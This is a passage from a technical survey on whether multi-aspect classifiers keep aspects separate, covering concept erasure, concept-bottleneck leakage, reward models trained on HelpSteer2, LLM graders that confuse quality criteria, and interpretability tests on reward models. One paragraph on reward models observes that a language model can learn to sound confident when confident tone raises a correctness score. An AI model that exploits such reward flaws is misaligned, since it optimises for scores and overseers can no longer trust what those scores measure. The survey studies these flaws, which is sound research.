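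The differences between layers are more informative than the scores. The probes were nonlinear, with 500 to 1,100 hidden units each. A probe with 600 inputs and 900 hidden units has 540,000 weights in its first layer, so it could learn much of the task itself instead of reading the aspect from the classifier's layer. Geed and colleagues report no control tasks to check for this. Their labels also came from a grammar parser and word lists, not human annotators, so the probes may have learned some of those tools' mistakes.

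### Removing an aspect from the hidden vector

Even a perfect linear probe with a good control task shows only that information is available in h. For example, a network's h could consist of three numbers, for the sentiment of the look, smell and taste sentences. Probes would recover all three without error. But if every output weights each number by one third, the network is the tone classifier, and its predictions for look, smell and taste are always identical.

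Concept erasure tests whether the outputs use the information. One method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows for smell:

1. Train a linear probe with weights u to predict the smell rating from h.
2. Remove the part of h that lies in the direction of u, by replacing h with h − ((u · h)/(u · u)) u.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always giving the most common answer.

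The researcher then feeds the changed vectors to the classifier's outputs and records how much each rating changes. In the network with three numbers, erasing the smell number would change all the ratings equally. If each output instead used only its own number, only the smell rating would change.

When ratings are correlated, however, the procedure can erase too much. Suppose h contains a perfect record of the smell label and another of the taste label, and each output uses only its own. The first probe finds the smell record, and erasing it leaves the taste prediction intact. But the taste record still predicts the smell label 82% of the time, so the second probe finds it and the procedure erases it too. The taste prediction then fails, which looks like cross-aspect reliance even though the network had none. Training the probes on equal numbers of reviews with each combination of smell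 and taste labels would avoid this, because the taste record would no longer predict the smell label and the procedure would stop after one direction.

Abraham and colleagues compared INLP and other methods with real edits of restaurant reviews, and INLP did only slightly better than random guessing. They looked only at the predicted overall rating, so their experiment doesn't show how erasing one aspect affects the ratings of the others.

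### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then calculates the final label from those predictions. For restaurant reviews, it might predict scores for food, service, ambiance and noise, and then use only these four scores to predict the overall rating. Someone who disagrees with the food score can correct it and see how the overall rating changes. Researchers call this kind of correction an intervention.

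These models are a direct test of whether labels are enough to keep concepts separate, because they are trained on a correct label for every concept. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used independent concepts, which made the test easy to interpret. They drew three random numbers, x, y and z, and gave the model seven features calculated from them. The three concepts were whether x, y and z were each positive, and the final label was whether at least two of them were positive.

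Each concept score predicted its own concept almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. But it also predicted the other two concepts with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, whereas a score with information about only its own concept would have an AUC of about 0.5. Mahinpei and colleagues call this information leakage. They report cross-concept AUCs above 0.6 for all the models they trained on these data, though one variant has a value of 0.59.

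An AUC of 0.65 is larger than it looks because a score that perfectly separates positive from negative x can reach an AUC of at most 0.75 for y. Such a score can convey information about y only through its order within each x group. Even if it ranked every case with positive y first within its group, it would lose the quarter of comparisons in which the case with positive y has negative x and the other case has positive x. The measured AUCs are about half to two thirds of the way from chance to this maximum.

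Leaving out a concept made the leakage worse. When the model had scores only for x and y, each score predicted the missing concept z with an AUC of about 0.75. The model's AUC for the final label was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the true labels for x and y. Training had put information about z into the scores for x and y.

### How a correct score can contain something else

Training the concepts and the final label together encourages leakage, but it also occurs when they are trained separately. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues first trained a network to recognize handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither. A second network then learned to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's scores for "four" and "five". Both scores should have been "no" for every image, which would have left the second network at 50% accuracy,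 but it reached 69%.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) explain this geometrically in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept score depends on how far an example lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and examples with different final labels can lie at different distances. They generated four clouds of points, two on each side of the boundary, so that the concept itself did not help predict the final label. With concept scores between 0 and 1, the second classifier still predicted the label correctly 85.6% of the time. When they rounded the scores to 0 or 1, its accuracy fell to 49.5%.

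A smell score could work the same way. It might be 0.95 for a beer with good smell and good taste and 0.75 for one with good smell and bad taste. Both scores correctly classify the smell as positive, so the accuracy for smell is perfect, but the score also reveals whether the taste is good.

A drawback of rounding is that it also discards the model's uncertainty about vague reviews. And it doesn't always stop leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a classifier yes-or-no labels for 100 random, meaningless concepts, and it could still tell odd digits from even ones with 78.3% accuracy. Making the concept features uncorrelated didn't stop leakage either, because uncorrelated features can still depend on each other. ConRAT's penalty for similar concept vectors may have the same limitation.

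### Measuring leakage when concepts are correlated

Several measures from 2025 try to quantify leakage. Parisini and Chakraborti (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, score leaked information about the final label separately from leaked information about other concepts. They report that the two scores strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, take the concepts least related to the final label and compare how well their true and predicted values predict that label. If the predicted values do better, they must contain extra information. They also measure how far each learned concept predicts several true ones. In their image experiments, accurate concepts did not necessarily score well on these measures.

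For aspect ratings, the definition has to allow for the correlation between the true ratings. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, counts a smell score as leaking information about taste if

I(smell score; taste rating) > I(smell rating; taste rating)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This correctly clears a perfect smell score, but it can miss heavy cross-aspect reliance in a noisy one. In the earlier two-signal model with r = 0.635 and v = 2, the most accurate classifier gives the smell sentence a weight of 0.302 and the taste sentence 0.148. Its smell prediction has a correlation of 0.54 with the taste rating. Because that is below the 0.635 between the true ratings, the definition finds no leakage. But a classifier that used only the smell sentence would have a correlation of just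 0.37.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, offer a formula that could avoid this problem. They measure how much the concept scores ĉ reveal about the final label y once the true concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty. The estimate compares the losses of two classifiers, one trained to predict y from the true concepts and the other from the true concepts and the scores together. On synthetic data, the estimate mostly fell as the leakage was reduced, although small datasets sometimes gave negative values, which are impossible in theory.

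To adapt the formula, let y be the taste rating, c the smell rating and ĉ the predicted smell score. The formula then tests whether, among beers with the same smell rating, those with a higher predicted smell score tend to have a higher taste rating. In the two-signal model, they do if the classifier uses the taste sentence as well as the smell sentence, but not if it uses only the smell sentence. The comparison needs the exact smell ratings. If four- and five-star beers were grouped as "positive", a score based only on the smell sentence could distinguish them and so give some information about their taste.

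### The locality test

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) study which parts of the input a score depends on, rather than what the score contains, which is what leakage measures are for. A prediction respects locality if it depends only on the part of the input that shows the concept. Their simplest images contain up to eight shapes, each a triangle or a square. The shapes are independent, so a model predicting one shape gains nothing by looking at the others.

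The models tested on these images, at every network depth, identified the shapes perfectly. Yet by changing pixels outside the relevant region, an attacker could move a concept score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by at least 0.4 on average, and by over 0.9 in networks with seven layers. This is a severe test because the altered images can be unlike anything in the training data.

In a milder test, they covered either the relevant part of the image or a part that belonged to another concept. The table shows the average change in the concept score for a standard bottleneck model.

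| Images | Relevant part covered | Irrelevant part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |

The model mostly passed on the independent shapes. On the bird photos, however, covering the bird's tail changed the tail prediction hardly more than covering something else did. Raman and colleagues explain that the model infers the tail's color from the body or head, much as a beer classifier can infer smell from taste. They also found that training on more combinations of concepts made the scores more stable when other concepts in an image changed. This fits the finding that rationale models do better when trained on reviews in which the aspects disagree.

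A newer design that represents each concept by a vector helped on only one of the two tests. It reduced the attacker's effect on the shapes from 1.000 to 0.724, but covering an irrelevant shape now changed its scores by 0.355, almost as much as covering the relevant one (0.380).

The D_{jk} test described earlier erases the sentences about one aspect, which is the text equivalent of covering part of an image. Replacing them with sentences from another review would make the text more natural. But the part of a review that covers one aspect is harder to define than a region of an image, because a phrase like "a lovely beer all round" is relevant to every aspect.

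### Whether leakage is always bad

Espinosa Zarlenga defends some forms of leakage. In practice, the list of concepts is nearly always incomplete, and a model limited to the listed concepts predicts the final label badly. On bird photos with just 22 labeled concepts, a model without leakage identified the species 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 additional unlabeled units reached 73.3%.

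The second model still used the concepts sensibly. Its training penalized mistakes it made after all its concept scores were replaced with the correct ones, and its predictions improved when someone corrected its concepts. Of the five units with the most influence on each species, an average of 4.3 were the same as in the model without leakage. Two training runs of that model shared 4.5, so the two models differed about as much as two runs of the same model. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

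This is a good argument for allowing extra information into the final prediction, but a weaker one for allowing taste into the smell score, because the extra information in the bird model had 500 units of its own. Espinosa Zarlenga also reports that the concept scores were about as accurate as those of the model without leakage. That doesn't rule out mixing, because Mahinpei and colleagues' scores were almost perfectly accurate and still contained information about other concepts.

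*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) makes the same distinction. It accepts that extra information about the final label can be useful if the concepts are incomplete, but considers information about other concepts always undesirable. For correlated aspects, "always" is too strong if it includes information that the true ratings share, since even a perfectly accurate smell score would contain some information about taste.

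### From images to reviews

The bottleneck results above come from images or generated numbers. EDUCE and ConRAT apply a similar idea to beer reviews, but they learn their concepts without aspect labels, so they can't show whether such labels keep the concepts separate. The closest text experiment covered here is Jain and colleagues' grid, which has supervised aspects but no final label that depends on them.

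The beer collection would suit a direct test, because every review has four aspect ratings and an overall score. A bottleneck model could predict the four ratings first, then the overall score from those predictions alone. The aspects don't fully determine the overall score, so joint training would favor encoding general enthusiasm in the smell or taste score, as Mahinpei and colleagues' model did with z. Training a second version with the aspect predictions rounded to whole stars would help estimate how much extra information the first version encodes in them. If rounding made the overall predictions much worse, the fractions of a star probably contained information beyond the four aspects, although some of the loss would come from discarding finer differences in the aspects themselves.

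## Models that grade AI answers on several qualities

People can't judge every answer a language model gives during training, so developers collect human judgments on a sample of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Many reward models output a single score, but others score qualities such as correctness and length separately, which makes them multi-aspect classifiers.

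Cross-aspect reliance can do more harm here than in beer reviews, because the language model learns to produce whatever raises the scores. If a confident tone also raises the correctness score, the language model can learn to sound confident.

### Five ratings for each answer

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents 21,362 rated answers to 10,681 prompts. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and the researchers kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best. The kappa in the table counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The last column refers to HelpSteer, an earlier collection with answers from a weaker model.

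| Quality | Mean score | Agreement between raters (kappa) | Correlation with helpfulness | Same correlation in HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 0.79 | 0.943 | 0.853 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.43 | 0.498 | 0.635 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.43 | 0.181 | 0.236 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.55 | 0.060 | 0.256 |

Helpfulness and correctness ratings are much more closely linked than any two beer ratings. A straight-line prediction from one accounts for 89% of the variation in the other, compared with 63% for taste and the overall score. Some of this link is legitimate, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that the link grew stronger because almost all the newer answers are coherent, so how helpful they are depends on their factual accuracy.

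But the two ratings also seem to share errors. If each published score is the average of three people whose agreement is 0.79, that average has a reliability of about 0.92. If the errors were independent, the correlation between the two ratings could be no higher than 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality. The actual correlation is slightly higher, which suggests a halo effect, though the calculation is rough.

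In the earlier two-signal model with a noise of 0.5, the correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness gives a best weight for predicting helpfulness of 0.449 on the helpfulness signal and 0.346 on the correctness signal. For helpfulness and verbosity, the weights are 0.666 and 0.013. Training for accurate helpfulness scores therefore strongly rewards using evidence about correctness and barely rewards using evidence about length.

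### Several scores from one vector

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on these ratings by adding a linear layer to a language model. The layer turns the vector the model produces at the end of an answer into five scores. This is the shared-encoder design used for beer reviews, with an encoder of 70 or 340 billion parameters. The larger version chose the better of two answers 92.0% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

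The researchers argue that a separate verbosity score helps the model distinguish long answers from good ones. The design allows this but doesn't enforce it, because the helpfulness weights can still depend on length. The low correlation between the ratings is probably a better safeguard than the separate score.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train the same kind of network on two sorts of data at once. One consists of answers with attribute ratings, as in HelpSteer2. The other consists of pairs in which someone preferred one answer, and such pairs are easier to collect. If f is the vector for a prompt and answer, the preference score is w_S · f and the score for attribute k is w_k · f. Training minimizes the sum of two losses, each averaged over its own dataset:

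−log σ(w_S · f(preferred) − w_S · f(rejected))

Σ_k (w_k · f − y_k)²

The first loss follows the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. The second is the squared error on the attribute ratings y_k. The two datasets can contain different prompts and answers.

The theory assumes that the attributes, taken together, go with the preference. Let α_k be the average amount by which the best linear predictor of attribute k scores preferred answers above rejected ones. The assumption is that Σ_k α_k ≥ 0. Zhang and colleagues then prove that

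average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

where c and ε are constants that are the same for every answer. An answer with a high preference score therefore can't have an arbitrarily low average attribute score.

Since the assumption concerns only the sum, it can hold even when people prefer answers that score lower on some attributes. For example, it holds for three attributes with gaps of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.3, where preferred answers score lower on the third. The result also concerns only the average, so a high preference score doesn't guarantee a high correctness score. If ε is large, a high preference score guarantees little about the average either.

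According to a second theorem, training the two parts together makes both more accurate when there is plenty of data. The theorem assumes that the preference and attribute scores are positively correlated, so that changes to the shared network that raise one tend to raise the other. In the proof, the extra information from attribute k depends on the squared overlap between the directions in which the two scores respond to the shared weights, so it would be zero if those directions were unrelated. This is a good reason to share a network but not to expect separate evidence, because the gain comes from what the scores have in common.

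The experiments also don't show whether joint training makes the correctness score a better measure of correctness. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HelpSteer2 ratings and 40,000 preference pairs, joint training raised the attribute scores' accuracy on RewardBench from 66.0% to 79.9%. But this test checks whether the better answer has the higher average attribute score, so accuracy would also rise if every attribute score moved toward general preference.

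Some attribute ratings come from language models rather than people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, train a reward model to give a separate score for each of ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination. The training ratings come from a language model prompted with the rules. If that language model mixes up the rules, the reward model learns to do the same, because its training treats the ratings as correct.

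### Graders that follow a written criterion

A prompted grader receives the text and a definition of one quality, writes a score, and starts again for the next quality. It takes the aspect as an input, like Yin and colleagues' review classifier and unlike a reward model with several outputs.

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) suspected that GPT-3.5 was confusing different qualities when it graded summaries. Its scores for different qualities were more strongly correlated than people's scores were, and its score for one quality sometimes matched human ratings of another quality better than human ratings of the same quality.

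To test this, the researchers arranged 11 qualities in a hierarchy. Grammar, for example, is part of fluency, which is part of readability, which is part of overall quality. They designed 18 edits, each meant to damage one quality and those above it in the hierarchy. GPT-4 applied the edits to 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables. The researchers had 40 people judge which qualities the edits affected. With detailed definitions, 94.4% of these judgments matched the intended effects.

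The table shows the average drop in GPT-3.5's scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for five of the edits. Bold figures are for the qualities each edit should affect.

| Edit | Grammar | Fluency | Coherence | Simplicity | Freedom from contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | **3.27** | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.54 | **3.68** | 2.52 |
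| Needlessly complex sentences | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.23 | **0.58** | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | **0.11** |

Changing the facts lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points, three quarters as much as it lowered the score for contradictions, although the grammar was still correct. Spelling mistakes also lowered the scores for unrelated qualities, but much less than they lowered those for grammar and fluency. So GPT-3.5 could partly separate grammar from the other qualities, but a factual contradiction lowered all of its scores.

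In the last two rows, sentence order hardly affected the scores for grammar or simplicity, but it hardly affected the score for coherence either. As with edited reviews, stable scores are little evidence that the qualities are scored separately unless the score that should change does change.

The full results cover 198 combinations of edit and quality. According to the hierarchy, the edit should not affect the quality in about 136 of them, but GPT-3.5's average score fell by at least half a point in 40 of these, or 29%. Three grammar edits and two edits that contradict the source account for 32 of the 40. Because the scores are averaged over many texts, they don't show what share of individual scores changed.

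GPT-4 detected the intended damage more reliably than GPT-3.5 but was worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically for grading, did worst on both measures and barely distinguished the qualities.

Hu and colleagues tried several changes to the instructions, but none produced a large, general improvement. They told the models to judge only the stated criterion, list the relevant problems before scoring, and check their own grading, and they included the definitions of the other qualities. The models' scores also changed in response to grammar mistakes and contradictions when the criterion was left blank. This suggests that the models apply a default standard of good text, which affects their scores regardless of the criterion in the prompt.

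All three graders are several generations old, so these figures don't show how often current models confuse criteria. But GPT-4 was more sensitive and less selective than GPT-3.5, which is a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem. Hu and colleagues released their edited texts, so the test is easy to repeat.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Testing a reward model with edited answers is harder when a language model makes the edits, because it tends to tidy up the rest of the text too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting each answer twice and comparing the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

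Let R(y) be the reward for answer y. Re(y, 1) is a rewrite that has the quality of interest, and Re(y, 0) is a rewrite that lacks it. For an answer that starts with the quality, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for an answer that starts without it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average over all the answers is the estimated effect of the quality on the reward. If rewriting always fixes typos, both texts in each comparison are free of typos, so the effect of fixing them cancels out.

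Reber and colleagues tested this with whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its reward. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. After GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, the reward was −5.6, mainly because the rewrite removed the typos. Comparing the original with this rewrite would make starting with a vowel appear to lower the reward by 2 points. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also had a reward of −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero.

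Across the whole collection, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero no matter how many typos the researchers added. Both the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of average rewards for reviews with and without the property became less accurate as they added more typos.

For real reward models, the method gave much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than plain averages did, and larger ones for sentiment. The researchers conclude that the well-known bias of reward models toward long answers may be largely an artifact of how people have measured it. In ordinary data, long answers differ from short ones in other ways that affect the reward.

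The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and that their influence on the reward adds to that of the quality itself. The first assumption is doubtful for qualities that tend to occur together. Suppose making an answer more helpful adds 50 words and making it less helpful removes 50. The answer rewritten once and the answer rewritten twice still differ by 50 words, so the estimated effect of helpfulness includes the effect of length. Rewriting twice removes the effects of habits such as fixing typos, but not of changes that naturally accompany the quality, which matter most in a test of separate evidence.

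### Edits that reverse a preference

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, look for changes that would make a reward model reverse its preference between two answers. They use 15 attributes, including correctness, clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o first finds the relevant words in an answer. It then rewrites the answer, focusing on those words, to make the preferred answer worse on that attribute or the rejected one better.

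In one example, a user asks for advice about a school exam. Rewriting the preferred answer to be vague lowers its reward, but it still scores higher than the other answer. Rewriting it to encourage cheating lowers its reward below the other answer's. Repeating this for many pairs shows how often changing each attribute reverses the ranking. The researchers applied the method to pairs from HelpSteer2 and two other collections, using three small reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters.

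They point out that splitting a reward into scores for correctness, relevance and so on doesn't explain where those scores come from. Their own method doesn't fully explain this either, because it covers only the overall preference. Whether an edit reverses that preference also depends on how close the two original rewards are. If they are 3.0 and 2.9, almost any edit can reverse it, but if they are 3.0 and 0.5, a serious edit may not.

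The edits also have to be grammatical, varied and close to the original, but they don't have to keep the other attributes fixed. Several of the 15 attributes overlap, such as helpfulness, informativeness and relevance. If removing useful details reverses the preference, it is hard to tell which of these attributes the model responded to.

### Attribution and intervention inside reward models

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying which internal parts of a reward model produce its score. Nadaf compared attribution with direct intervention on two publicly available 8-billion-parameter models. Skywork outputs one score, while ArmoRM combines 19 scores with weights that depend on the prompt.

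Both models have 32 layers, and each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Every part adds a vector to a running total, so a linear score r can be written as a sum:

r = w · h₀ + Σ_l (w · a_l + w · m_l) + b

Here h₀ is the initial vector, a_l and m_l are the contributions of the attention part and the MLP in layer l, and w contains the output weights. Attribution gives each of the 64 parts its own term in the sum.

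The intervention, called activation patching, runs the model on the preferred answer but replaces one part's activity with its activity on the rejected answer. The change in the score shows how much that part mattered. If attribution were a good guide to this, both methods would rank the 64 parts in a similar order. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
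|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

Attribution didn't predict the effect of patching in either model. For helpfulness in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest attribution scores (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91) but almost no effect when patched. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention part (6.09).

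Each correlation in this table comes from a single pair of answers, whereas Nadaf's other experiments used about 695 pairs per model. Other examples could give considerably different numbers, but six values this low would be surprising if the two methods usually agreed.

He attributes this to other parts of the network compensating when a late one changes. Compensation can't fully explain the result for the last MLP, because only a normalization step and the output weights follow it. That MLP may add a similar amount to the score for both answers, so that swapping its activity changes little. A large effect in the first layers doesn't mean that they judge helpfulness, because replacing activity there changes what every later layer receives, much as replacing the text would.

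The library also lists the ten parts with the highest attribution scores on pairs that test each of four qualities: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Any two lists shared nine or ten parts in Skywork, but six to eight in ArmoRM. Nadaf takes this as a sign that the model with several objectives uses more specialized parts. But the lists come from attribution, which was unreliable in his own experiment. The comparison is also between different sets of answers, not between the model's outputs for different qualities. The library can extract the weights for each of ArmoRM's 19 scores, so a more direct test would be to patch each part and record how all 19 change.

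### What carries over from reviews

Training clearly gives reward models an incentive to use evidence about one quality when scoring another, and for helpfulness and correctness this incentive is stronger than in beer reviews. Attribution and intervention methods again disagree. Jain and Wallace found only weak agreement between attention and erasure in review classifiers, and Nadaf found none between attribution and patching. As with reviews, editing one quality can change the scores for others, but the evidence for this comes from prompted graders. None of these experiments edits one quality at a time and records every output of a trained reward model, so they don't show whether its correctness score depends on evidence that its helpfulness score does not.

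Rationale precision and sentence erasure, two methods for testing review classifiers, have no obvious equivalent for models that grade AI answers. A beer review often has one sentence about smell and another about taste, but an AI answer has no separate sentence about its correctness. The same statement can make the answer correct, helpful and long. Tests of these models have to compare edited answers or internal features instead.

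Selecting answers whose ratings differ substantially would also leave little data. Given the averages, spread and correlation of the ratings in HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness can differ by two points or more in at most 5% of answers, or about 1,000. That may be enough for a test set but is very little for training.

An edited test set could create such cases deliberately. One edit could insert a factual error without changing an answer's length or style, and another could add harmless padding to a correct answer. Running a HelpSteer2 model on the originals and the edits would show how each edit changes all five scores. As with reviews, human ratings of the edited texts could show how much the helpfulness score should fall because of the factual error. If padding lowered the model's correctness score while people's correctness ratings stayed the same, the model would be using length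 as evidence about correctness.
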